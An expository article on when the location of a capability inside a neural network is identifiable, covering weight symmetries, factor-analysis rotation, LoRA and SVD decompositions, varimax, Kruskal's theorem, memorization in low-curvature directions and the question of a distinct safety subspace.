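# When the location of a capability inside a neural network is identifiable

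## What it means for a location to be identifiable

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the training data, but nobody specifies where the network should store what it learns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of trained networks, try to find out. They report that a fact is stored in certain neurons of a language model, or that one direction in its internal state controls whether the model refuses a request. Others use these reports to try to correct a wrong fact or remove dangerous knowledge by changing only the weights at the reported location.

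Each report of this kind is a localization claim, meaning a claim that a given capability is located in a given part of a network, judged by a given criterion. A capability here is a fact, a skill or a behaviour, defined by the inputs on which researchers test it. The claim implies that only one part of the network meets the criterion. This is sometimes true, but in other cases several parts meet it equally well, and which of them a researcher reports depends on the method or on a random starting point.

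Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the evidence allows only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied the term to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. In networks small enough to search exhaustively, they found that many incompatible explanations met the field's usual criteria. Researchers had questioned whether each concept has a single location long before this. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues discussed in 1986 how a network can spread a concept over many units, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

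### The parts of a network

Most networks compute in layers. A layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple function to each result. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each output number comes from a unit called a neuron, and the list of outputs for one input is the layer's activation. Activations change with the input, but the weights do not. The transformer, the design behind current language models, also has attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

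An activation of *n* numbers is a point in a space of *n* dimensions. Researchers often use a direction in that space to represent one concept and call that direction a feature. All linear combinations of a few directions form a subspace.

A network can store more features in a layer than the layer has neurons, which is called superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must hold three features, along directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one feature is present, a later layer can recover it by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction. The present feature scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zeros. When two features occur together, they interfere and each scores only 0.5, so the scheme works best for features that rarely coincide. The first neuron responds to all three features and the second responds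 to two, so neither neuron corresponds to a single feature.

To learn what a component does, researchers intervene on it. Ablation removes its contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Patching overwrites the activation with the value it takes on another input. Say a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". A researcher runs a second prompt about the Colosseum, stores one component's activation, and reruns the first prompt with the stored value in place. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the effect as

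Y(x, m(x′)) − Y(x, m(x)),

where x is the first prompt, x′ the second, m the component's activation and Y a score for the output, such as the probability of "Paris". For one pair of prompts a computer can calculate this number exactly.

### What remains unknown when every weight is readable

In statistics the thing to be learned is out of sight. A statistician has data and wants to know something about the process behind them. Maclaren and Nicholson (2019), in *What can be estimated?*, quote the standard definition from research on causal inference. A query Q is identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy the assumptions and predict the same data also agree on the query:

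P(M₁) = P(M₂) ⇒ Q(M₁) = Q(M₂).

If two models fit the data perfectly and disagree about Q, no quantity of further data of the same kind will settle Q.

Identifiability matters for a neural network even though anyone with the weights can compute every activation and repeat any experiment. The weights don't specify how to divide the network into meaningful parts or which capabilities to assign to those parts. The architecture supplies some boundaries (layers, heads, neurons), but superposition gives reason to doubt that these are the boundaries that matter.

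*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) formally defines an interpretability task by three things: a set of admissible explanations, a set of questions about the network that an explanation should answer, and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest expected error, apart from symmetries the researcher has declared acceptable in advance. The researcher chooses all three, so identifiability is a property of a question about the network rather than of the network itself.

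When several answers tie, they form an equivalence class: the set of all answers that the evidence and the criterion cannot tell apart. In the terms of Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, estimation can then determine the class without determining which member of it is correct. How much harm this does depends on how the members differ. Mathematicians say that an answer is "unique up to" some change if any two members of the class differ only by that change. Four changes come up again and again:

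| Unique up to | What the evidence still fixes | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | every part | the numbering of the parts |
| Rescaling | the line along which each part points | its length, and its sign if negative factors are allowed |
| Rotation | the subspace, with the lengths and angles in it | every individual axis |
| Any invertible linear map | the subspace | axes, lengths and angles |

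A claim that one particular direction carries a concept still holds after the changes in the first two rows, because renaming or stretching a direction does not change where it points. The claim fails after the change in the third row, a problem psychologists already knew from factor analysis. A claim about the whole subspace holds after all four changes.

### A network with two weights

The smallest example has one input, two weights in sequence and no ReLU:

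y = w₁·w₂·x.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ and w₂, whose product is 6. The weights could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or −12 and −0.5. For any nonzero number c, replacing w₁ with c·w₁ and w₂ with w₂/c leaves every output unchanged. The network's behaviour therefore determines only the product of the two weights.

We can read the weights of an actual network, 2 and 3, and correctly state that the second is larger. But this would be false of a network with weights 3 and 2, which gives the same output for every input. The statement therefore describes one way of writing the function down, not where the sixfold multiplication happens. Experiments do not locate the multiplication either. Ablating either weight reduces the output to zero, so each appears responsible for the whole effect.

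An extra assumption can shrink the class. If the two weights must have equal magnitude, they are either both about 2.45 or both about -2.45. The function provides no evidence about whether the assumption is true.

Real layers have matrices of weights instead of single numbers, so there are more ways to change the weights without changing the function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the general form. For two linear layers W₂W₁x, any invertible matrix g yields new weights W₂g⁻¹ and gW₁ that compute the same function, since g⁻¹g cancels. The activation between the layers changes from W₁x to gW₁x, so what its first coordinate represents can change completely.

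Transformers have this freedom too. In the original design, an attention head compares a query vector with a key vector, and a matching change to the key can cancel the effect of multiplying the query by an invertible matrix. The individual coordinates of a query therefore have no fixed meaning.

### The symmetries of a ReLU layer

Nonlinear functions remove most of this freedom, though two kinds of change remain possible. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation that mixes neurons before the ReLU generally cannot be undone afterwards.

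Reordering the neurons in a layer does not change the network's outputs if each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings.

The other change is positive rescaling. For any λ > 0, max(0, λz) = λ·max(0, z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves its contribution to the next layer unchanged. For example, a neuron with incoming weights 1 and −2, bias 1 and outgoing weight 3 makes the same contribution as one with incoming weights 10 and −20, bias 10 and outgoing weight 0.3. The second neuron's activation is ten times as large, so anyone who measured importance by activation size would rate it ten times as important, even though the two neurons contribute equally.

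For some weights, reordering and rescaling are not the only changes that leave the network's function the same. For example, a neuron that never switches on contributes nothing whether its bias is 0 or −1, but neither reordering nor rescaling turns one bias into the other. Experimental estimates in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) suggest that such additional changes become more common with depth, and rarer as the input and the layers grow wider together.

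*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two wide has an open set of weights (one where any small enough change stays in the set) that the network's function determines up to reordering and positive rescaling of the hidden neurons. The number of independent ways the function can vary is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, since each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 parameters, counting biases, and its function can vary in 10 independent ways.

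There are open sets of weights in which the weights can vary continuously without changing the network's function, even though no neuron can be removed. So a network can be as small as possible for its function and still not be unique. Even when a well-behaved region of weights exists, training may not end up in it.

These theorems concern the function on all possible inputs. A capability covers only some of those inputs, and with fewer inputs, more changes to the weights leave the outputs the same. If the only test input to a layer is (1, 0), the second column of its weight matrix can take any values without changing the result. Zhao and colleagues treat such symmetries, which hold only on part of the data, as a separate class. They matter at least as much for localization as symmetries that hold on every input.

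### Two pathways in one fixed network

The location of a capability can be undetermined even when all of a network's weights are known. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which the wiring is completely known. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1.

A set of nodes can be called responsible for the output if it reproduces the output when everything outside the set is ablated to zero. A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass this test. Preferring the smallest set rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied. No further preference for simplicity can break the tie, because the two nodes are exactly symmetric.

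We can break the tie by also requiring an explanation to predict the output when someone forces A to 1 and, separately, when someone forces B to 1. In the full network, either intervention makes the output 1 whatever the input. An explanation that leaves out A gets the first result wrong when X is 0, and one that leaves out B gets the second wrong. Only the explanation that includes both predicts both results correctly. More generally, when some admissible explanation is exactly right, requiring more predictions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. The useful interventions were obvious here from the wiring, but they are hard to find in a large network, where redundant pathways may appear on some inputs and not on others.

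### Uniqueness, error, stability and truth

A localization result can change between runs for several reasons, which need different remedies.

Estimation error is the most familiar obstacle. A patching effect can be measured exactly for one pair of prompts, but a claim about a capability concerns an average over many prompts, and a researcher tests only a sample. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 resampled datasets and repeated the entire search for the responsible components on each. The selected components varied widely, in part because the exact effects vary from prompt to prompt. More data reduces this kind of error, but it doesn't help a researcher choose between A and B in the two-pathway network, because they remain tied even after every possible input has been tested.

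A unique estimate can still be too unstable to use. Suppose an activation is a mixture of two features along the directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.001). The amount of each feature is unique, but an error of 0.001 in the activation's second coordinate changes each amount by 1. Maclaren and Nicholson therefore treat identifiability as one of three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution must exist, be unique, and not jump when the data change slightly.

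Seed stability is the degree to which a method gives the same answer when rerun from a different random start, and researchers can measure it directly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured it for sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 dictionary entries on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Such disagreement may mean that many dictionaries are equally good, or that training stops at different imperfect ones. It may also be limited to individual features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features that do not recur individually still span subspaces that do.

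Agreement between runs is evidence for uniqueness, but it is weaker than it looks because the training procedure can produce it. If the two-weight network is trained from small random weights by gradient descent in very small steps, the difference w₁² − w₂² stays constant. It begins near zero, so it ends near zero, and nearly every run finishes with both weights close to 2.45 in size. This agreement comes from the training procedure, since the function does not require the weights to be equal in size. Analysts' choices can also produce agreement. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which tested combinations of seven choices in circuit analysis, warns that such flexibility can manufacture a claim of stability.

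Identifiability does not establish that a true answer exists. A method can return one best direction for a concept that the network does not represent by a direction, just as least squares can fit a unique, reproducible straight line to curved data. Joshi and colleagues treat identifiability as a statement about what structure one can recover, not about what entities exist. Barez and colleagues list the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems.

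One partial check is to run the same method on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports such a test on BERT, an early language model. Probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from an activation, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance at every layer. But they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes trained on 100 copies of the model with random weights, so sentiment was readable even without the network having learned anything about it.

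### Three senses of "located"

That experiment also raises the question of what "located" should mean. Researchers who study knowledge in language models use the word for at least three properties.

Representational localization means that the information can be read from a small set of units alone, which researchers typically show with a probe. The information may also be readable elsewhere, so to show that it is mostly in that set, a researcher also has to compare the set with others of the same size.

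Causal localization means that intervening on a small set of units changes the behaviour in a specified way. The evidence comes from ablation or patching, and a researcher has to say whether the results are meant to show that the units are necessary, sufficient or both.

Editable localization means that changing the weights in a restricted region alters the capability as intended and leaves other behaviour intact. A successful edit shows that the behaviour can be controlled through that region, but does not show that the region stored the knowledge or that editing another region would have worked less well.

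Results from probing, ablation and editing do not carry over to one another. In the two-pathway network, node A represents the input perfectly, so a probe would succeed there. Ablating A changes nothing, because B is enough to produce the same output. Editing A alone can make the network always output 1, but making it always output 0 requires editing both nodes or the step that combines them. This last difference matters most for deleting knowledge, because a location where an edit can add a behaviour may not be one where an edit can remove it.

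The gap between reading a property and causing behavior also appears in trained models. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, in which how easily a property could be read from a model was unrelated to how much it mattered for the model's task. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about refusal, the tendency of a chat model to decline certain requests. A successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, and a successful intervention shows that changing the layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but neither shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.

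### Four questions for a localization claim

Whether a localization claim has a unique answer depends on four things, which its author may or may not have stated.

1. What is the unit? It may be a neuron, a direction, a subspace, a group of connected components or a piece of the weights. A claim can fail for directions and hold for the subspace that contains them.
2. What criterion must a location meet? This includes the sense of "located", the test inputs, and the intervention or measure of error.
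3. Which changes leave the criterion unmoved? They generate the equivalence class. For the two-weight network they are the rescalings by c; for the two pathways under the ablation criterion, adding a redundant node or exchanging A for B.
4. Which assumption removes those changes? It may restrict the admissible answers, as a demand for equal weights does, or add evidence, as the forced values of A and B do.

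Published work most often omits the answer to the fourth question. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the assumptions behind common methods. Patching studies assume that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that the patch does not activate a normally inactive pathway, and that the output score measures the property of interest. Work with sparse autoencoders assumes, among other things, that the learned dictionary matches the model's own features rather than an arbitrary rotation of them. Some of these assumptions can be tested. For example, naming A alone as the location in the two-pathway network violates the first patching assumption, and forcing B to 1 reveals this.

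## Low-rank decompositions and the rotation problem of factor analysis

Psychologists met the problem of arbitrary directions in the 1930s, when they tried to infer a few mental abilities from scores on many tests. Their method, factor analysis, treats each person's scores as mixtures of a few unobserved quantities called factors:

x = Lf + e.

Here x lists a person's *p* test scores, f lists the *r* factors, and e holds the part of each score that is specific to that test. Each entry of the table L, called a loading, gives the effect of one factor (column) on one test (row). The standard version assumes that the factors are uncorrelated with variance 1, that the entries of e are uncorrelated with the factors and with each other, and that everything follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

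A rotation is a matrix R for which RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Replacing L with LR and f with Rᵀf changes nothing observable, because (LR)(Rᵀf) = Lf. The new factors are again uncorrelated with variance 1, so the rotated model meets every assumption that the original met. The covariances of the scores are

Σ = LLᵀ + Ψ,

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of the variances peculiar to each test, and (LR)(LR)ᵀ equals LLᵀ. Means and covariances describe a Gaussian distribution completely, so no amount of data can favour L over LR. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, credit Anderson and Rubin with formalizing this objection in 1956.

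Suppose three verbal tests each have loadings (0.8, 0) and three mathematical tests each have loadings (0, 0.8), with a unique variance of 0.36 for every test. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.64, and tests of different kinds do not correlate. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the loadings to (0.57, 0.57) for the verbal tests and (0.57, −0.57) for the mathematical tests. The first factor now looks like general ability and the second like a leaning towards words over numbers, but the correlations between tests are unchanged. Both descriptions refer to the same plane in the space of test scores, and the data determine that plane but not the axes within it. If the factors may also correlate with each other, any invertible matrix can replace R.

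The algebra is the same when x is a layer's activation and the columns of L are candidate directions for concepts.

### Separating shared from unique variance

Even the plane is identifiable only if Σ splits into LLᵀ and Ψ in just one way. With one factor and two tests, the covariance between the tests gives only the product of the loadings. If it is 0.36, the loadings could be 0.6 and 0.6, or 0.9 and 0.4, with different unique variances keeping each test's total variance the same. These two loading vectors point in different directions. Adding a third test determines the loadings up to sign, because the three covariances then give λ₁² = σ₁₂σ₁₃/σ₂₃. A one-factor model therefore needs at least three nonzero loadings, as *Sparse Bayesian Factor Analysis when the Number of Factors is Unknown* (2018) notes.

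For several factors, *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2025) quotes a sufficient condition from Anderson and Rubin. The data determine Ψ, and determine L up to rotation, if deleting any one row of L always leaves two separate sets of rows that each have rank *r*, meaning that each set spans all *r* dimensions. The six tests above meet this condition. For example, deleting a verbal test leaves two verbal and three mathematical tests, enough for two separate verbal–mathematical pairs. With only two verbal tests to begin with, the condition would fail. *When it counts* (2023) lists a consequence of the condition that is easier to check. Every column of L must have at least three nonzero entries, every pair of columns must have nonzero entries in at least five rows, and both must remain true after any invertible recombination of the columns.

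A cruder test compares the number of covariances with the number of unknowns. The covariances outnumber the unknowns when

r < (2p + 1 − √(8p + 1)) / 2,

a limit called the Ledermann bound. It equals 3 for six tests. Two factors leave 17 unknowns, after allowing for rotation, against 21 distinct variances and covariances. Counting does not settle identifiability in either direction, however. *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020) points out that a model above the bound is not necessarily unidentifiable. And a single factor that affects only two of the six tests remains ambiguous, although one is well below three.

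### Low-rank updates to a network's weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to train a large model further using relatively few trainable parameters. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns an update ΔW = BA, called an adapter, where B has only *r* columns and A only *r* rows, and *r* is often 8 or 16. The update is a sum of *r* pieces, each the product of one column of B and the matching row of A. These pieces need not correspond to individual skills.

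But B and A have the same freedom as any two linear layers in sequence. For any invertible matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A).

*Beyond Factor Aggregation* (2026) defines a LoRA update as an equivalence class of factor pairs. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves that all pairs in a class share the same projections onto the subspaces that the two factors span. The eight-dimensional subspace of outputs that a rank-8 adapter affects is therefore identifiable, but the individual columns of its factor B have no fixed meaning.

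The smallest example is the 2×2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged. It equals e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ, where e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). It also equals u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ, where u₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and u₂ = (0.71, −0.71) lie along axes turned by 45 degrees. A third decomposition uses axes that are not perpendicular. It adds the column (1, 0) times the row (1, −10) to the column (10, 1) times the row (0, 1). All three sums give the same matrix, but deleting the first component has a different effect in each.

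| Axes | Rows of the matrix left after deletion | Output for input (1, 0) | Output for input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Turned by 45° | (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Not perpendicular | (0, 10) and (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (10, 1) |

An experimenter who deleted component 1 would conclude that it handles only the first input in the first case, that it handles half of each input in the second, and that it suppresses a large response to the second input in the third. Kim (2026) proves the general result in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. The pieces stay the same, apart from their numbering, only if R just reorders and rescales. The size of the deleted piece (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) has a positive minimum over all choices of R, but no maximum.

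Rescaling alone can make a ranking of the pieces by their gradients, which measure how strongly the training loss responds to each weight, unreliable. Kim trained six adapters, then multiplied columns of B by constants and divided the matching rows of A by the same constants, which changed no predictions. But the lists of the twelve top-ranked pieces before and after rescaling had a median overlap of only 42% for the three sentiment classifiers and 33% for the three paraphrase detectors. Giving each column and its matching row equal length before scoring restored complete agreement. This does not help when R mixes the pieces.

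The query and key weights of attention heads have the same weakness, because they can be rescaled without changing the function the network computes. Kim used gradients to choose the 22 least important heads in a sentiment classifier, once with the original weights and once with rescaled weights. The two selections differed in four heads. Removing one set left the classifier at 50.92% accuracy, close to guessing, while removing the other left it at 94.84%. These rescalings don't change a head's whole contribution, and when Kim instead removed each head's contribution and measured the change in output, the three most important heads were the same before and after rescaling in all 66 tests.

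### Uniqueness by convention

The singular value decomposition (SVD) removes the ambiguity by requiring perpendicular directions. It writes any matrix as

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the input directions vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, the output directions uᵢ are too, and the singular values σᵢ are positive and in descending order. If no two singular values are equal, the pieces are unique. *W2T* (2026) uses the SVD of BA as a standard form for adapters, because every factorization of the same update leads to it.

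The 2×2 identity matrix has two equal singular values, so the SVD does not determine its singular directions. When singular values are nearly equal, the directions are unique, but a small change to the matrix can turn them a lot. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has the coordinate axes as its singular directions, and changing its two zeros to 0.005 turns those directions by 22.5 degrees. Nearly equal singular values are common in practice. *A Spectral Perspective on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) shows a trained layer in which most singular values lie in a bulk close to their distribution at random initialization, while a few stand apart. The directions of those few are better determined.

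The SVD uses perpendicular directions by convention, but there is no obvious reason for a network's mechanisms to have perpendicular directions. Suppose a layer has two mechanisms whose output directions are not perpendicular. One turns the input (1, 0) into (1, 0) and the other turns (0, 1) into (0.6, 0.8), so W has rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). The SVD of W is unique, with singular values 1.26 and 0.63, but its input directions lie at 45 degrees to those of the mechanisms. Each piece of the SVD mixes the two mechanisms equally, so deleting the leading piece damages both.

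The function a ReLU network computes also does not determine the SVD of its layers. If W feeds two ReLU neurons, multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but can move the leading input direction of W from 45 degrees to about 31.

Training can also be designed to prefer some axes. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) argues that scores for single pieces of an adapter are meaningful only if training breaks the symmetry, and it proposes a probabilistic training method that does so. The method's ordering of the pieces by importance was much closer to the SVD order than random orderings were. This shows that the method finds a consistent basis, but not that each piece is a separate skill, because the SVD order is itself a convention.

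### When sparsity reveals the axes

Louis Leon Thurstone, one of the founders of factor analysis, proposed choosing the rotation that puts the most zeros in the table of factors, which he called simple structure. He later wrote that the idea met "a storm of protest from the statisticians". In 1958 Henry Kaiser turned it into a formula, varimax, which looks for the rotation that makes the squared entries of each column as unequal as possible. For a table M with *n* rows, it maximizes the sum over columns of

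(1/n) Σᵢ mᵢ⁴ − ((1/n) Σᵢ mᵢ²)².

In the example of the six tests, this score is 0.205 for the verbal and mathematical axes and 0 for the axes rotated by 45 degrees, where all the squared loadings are equal. Varimax therefore selects the verbal and mathematical axes. If the factors are Gaussian, both sets of axes fit equally well, so the data provide no evidence for this choice.

Rohe and Zeng argue that the choice of rotation can be more than taste. They start from James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that independent variables must be Gaussian if their joint distribution is unchanged by rotation. If independent factors have any other distribution, the direction of their axes affects the distribution of the data. Varimax can find those axes when the factors are leptokurtic, which means roughly that they have heavier tails than a Gaussian. More precisely, their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a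 Gaussian. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A factor that is 0 in nine cases out of ten and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability has variance 0.1, average fourth power 0.1 and kurtosis 10. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, is leptokurtic if its kurtosis exists. Sparsity, which Thurstone looked for by eye, is therefore enough to supply the missing condition.

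Their main identification result assumes that the factors are independent, leptokurtic and scaled to variance 1, and that the cases are independent draws from one distribution. With unlimited data, varimax then recovers every factor up to order and sign. For example, they analysed which words occur in 300,000 *New York Times* articles. Plots of the principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most) showed streaks running out from the centre, and varimax aligned these streaks with the axes.

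The streaks make the assumption partly testable. Thurstone warned that if the points fill a circle evenly, no placement of the axes will be convincing. Independence is harder to defend for a language model, where concepts such as France and Paris tend to occur together. Sample size also matters. In *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, Han (2022) derives conditions under which varimax works or fails as the number of factors grows or the excess kurtosis shrinks. Independent component analysis also relies on non-Gaussian sources.

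### A third dimension in the data

Another way to fix the axes, without assuming perpendicularity or sparsity, is to observe the same components in several mixtures. Suppose the identity matrix describes a system under one condition, and the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) describes it under a second, where the same two components have different strengths. The original axes explain both matrices, with the first component doubled in the second, but the axes at 45 degrees cannot produce the second matrix because any weighted sum of u₁u₁ᵀ and u₂u₂ᵀ has equal diagonal entries.

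Joseph Kruskal's theorem generalizes this. Stack the matrices into a three-way array T and write it as a sum of *r* terms aᵢ⊗bᵢ⊗cᵢ, where aᵢ and bᵢ give a component's output and input directions and cᵢ lists its strength under each condition. The Kruskal rank *k* of a set of vectors is the largest number such that every choice of *k* vectors from the set is linearly independent. In the form given by *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026), the decomposition is unique, up to order and scaling, if

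2r ≤ k_a + k_b + k_c − 2.

The example just meets this condition, with *r* = 2 and all three Kruskal ranks equal to 2. The components can outnumber the dimensions. *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) gives a limit of 3*a*/2 − 1 components for vectors of dimension *a*, or 14 components in 10 dimensions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary (*A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, 2009).

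A single weight matrix is a two-way table, so the theorem does not apply to it. Adapters for several related tasks could supply the third dimension, but only if their components had the same directions in every adapter and differed in strength.

### Does memorization lie in low-curvature directions?

The most developed recent claim about directions in weight space concerns memorization. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) decomposed the weights of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, by the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. Each memorized passage produces sharp curvature in its own directions, but these look flat when curvature is averaged over many texts. Directions that many texts share stay curved. Merullo and colleagues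 therefore expected to find memorization in the directions with the lowest average curvature.

For each weight matrix, they computed a correlation matrix for the incoming activations and another for the gradients at the output, each of which has perpendicular eigenvectors. An eigenvector *v* of the activation matrix and an eigenvector *u* of the gradient matrix define a piece of the weights, uvᵀ, and the product of their eigenvalues estimates the curvature along it. Their edit kept the highest-curvature pieces, up to 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They compared it with an edit that deleted small singular values and with a method trained on examples of memorized text.

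| Edit | Exact recitation of training passages | Exact recitation of historical quotes | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Low curvature, layers 23–25 | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Small singular values, layer 21 | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so both edits also did some general harm. They suppressed recitation almost equally well and raised perplexity by almost the same amount, although they changed different layers and used different directions. If a location counts as the place of memorization when deleting it stops recitation, at least two locations qualify. The experiment supports the claim that low-curvature directions contribute to memorization, but not the claim that memorization resides only there.

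The curvature basis does better on other measurements. In an image classifier that had memorized random labels for 10% of its training images, both edits cut recall of those labels to 3.5%. The classifier gave the true label for 66.5% of those images after the curvature edit, compared with 58.9% after the SVD edit. The curvature edit therefore separated memorization from general ability more cleanly in this classifier, but comparing two bases cannot show that the better one is unique.

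The deleted directions also carried more than memorized text. The edited language model kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning, but only 74–86% on answering factual questions from memory and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, it repeated the original model's reasoning word for word but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized arithmetic, or that exact calculation may need narrowly used directions, but their results don't show which explanation is right. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) cautions that if deleting small singular values improves reasoning, this would not prove that reasoning lies in the large ones, because the deletion may have removed distracting associations.

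The curvature basis also depends on the choice of coordinates. In models with gated layers, such as OLMo-2, a channel's incoming "up" weights can, by Kim's argument, be scaled up by any factor without changing the function if its outgoing weights are scaled down by the same factor. This rescaling changes the gradients, which changes the curvature basis and the pieces an edit would delete. The basis is unique for a given set of weights and a given dataset, but not for a given function.

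Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested how much the dataset matters. They trained small image classifiers and computed each layer's curvature matrix exactly, whereas Merullo and colleagues had approximated it. One classifier had to memorize 500 images of pure noise. When they kept only the top 45 or so directions of its first layer, it still classified ordinary images almost as well as before, but it classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, no cutoff separated the two kinds of image.

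Bernstein and colleagues tested another classifier, which had memorized wrong labels for 10% of its images. When they computed the curvature on correctly labelled images alone, the top directions in a late layer separated true from memorized labels. The separation weakened when they used the full training data. The method therefore works best for finding memorization when the researcher already knows which examples are clean, and a localization claim has to specify the dataset used.

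They also used a solvable linear model to show how useful knowledge can be among the deleted directions. In this model, irrelevant features have variance 1, and a useful feature can be distinguished from them only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(d/(n − r)), where *d* is the number of irrelevant features, *n* the number of examples and *r* the number of useful features. With *d* = 100 and *n* − *r* = 400, the threshold is 1.5. A useful feature with variance 1.4 would be indistinguishable from the irrelevant ones, and deleting the low end of the spectrum would remove both.

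### Is there a safety subspace?

Several proposed defences assume that safety training changes a model along a few directions that developers could protect during later training. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five open language models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They subtracted each model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards and took the leading singular directions of the difference. Barring ties between singular values, this gives a unique subspace for each chosen number of directions.

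They then trained the models further, either on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that lay in the candidate subspace. Both kinds of training were more effective in the candidate subspace than in random subspaces of the same size. In a second experiment, they mixed 20% harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the part of the update in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did with random subspaces, but mathematical ability fell faster. Any update in the leading directions has a large effect on behaviour, so protecting those directions would have restricted useful learning as well as harmful learning.

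## Independent component analysis, linear and nonlinear

Varimax finds the axes of independent factors when the factors have heavy tails. Independent component analysis (ICA) works for almost any independent factors, provided that they are not Gaussian. A typical use is to separate voices when several microphones have each picked up a different mixture of the speakers. The model is

x = As,

where s lists *n* independent sources, x lists *n* measurements and A is an invertible matrix. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, list three differences from factor analysis: the sources are non-Gaussian, there are as many sources as measurements, and there is no noise term. If we apply the model to a network, x is an activation and each source is the strength of one concept.

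### Whitening leaves a rotation

The scale of a source is arbitrary, so we can give every source variance 1. The covariance matrix of the measurements is then AAᵀ. The first step, whitening, multiplies the measurements by a matrix that makes them uncorrelated with variance 1. The new mixing matrix times its transpose is then the identity, so the new mixing matrix is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. With two sources, whitening reduces four unknown numbers to one angle.

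This is the rotation that factor analysis leaves undetermined when the factors are Gaussian. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the data determine the sources and the columns of A up to order and scale, including sign. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to work by Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich in the 1950s.

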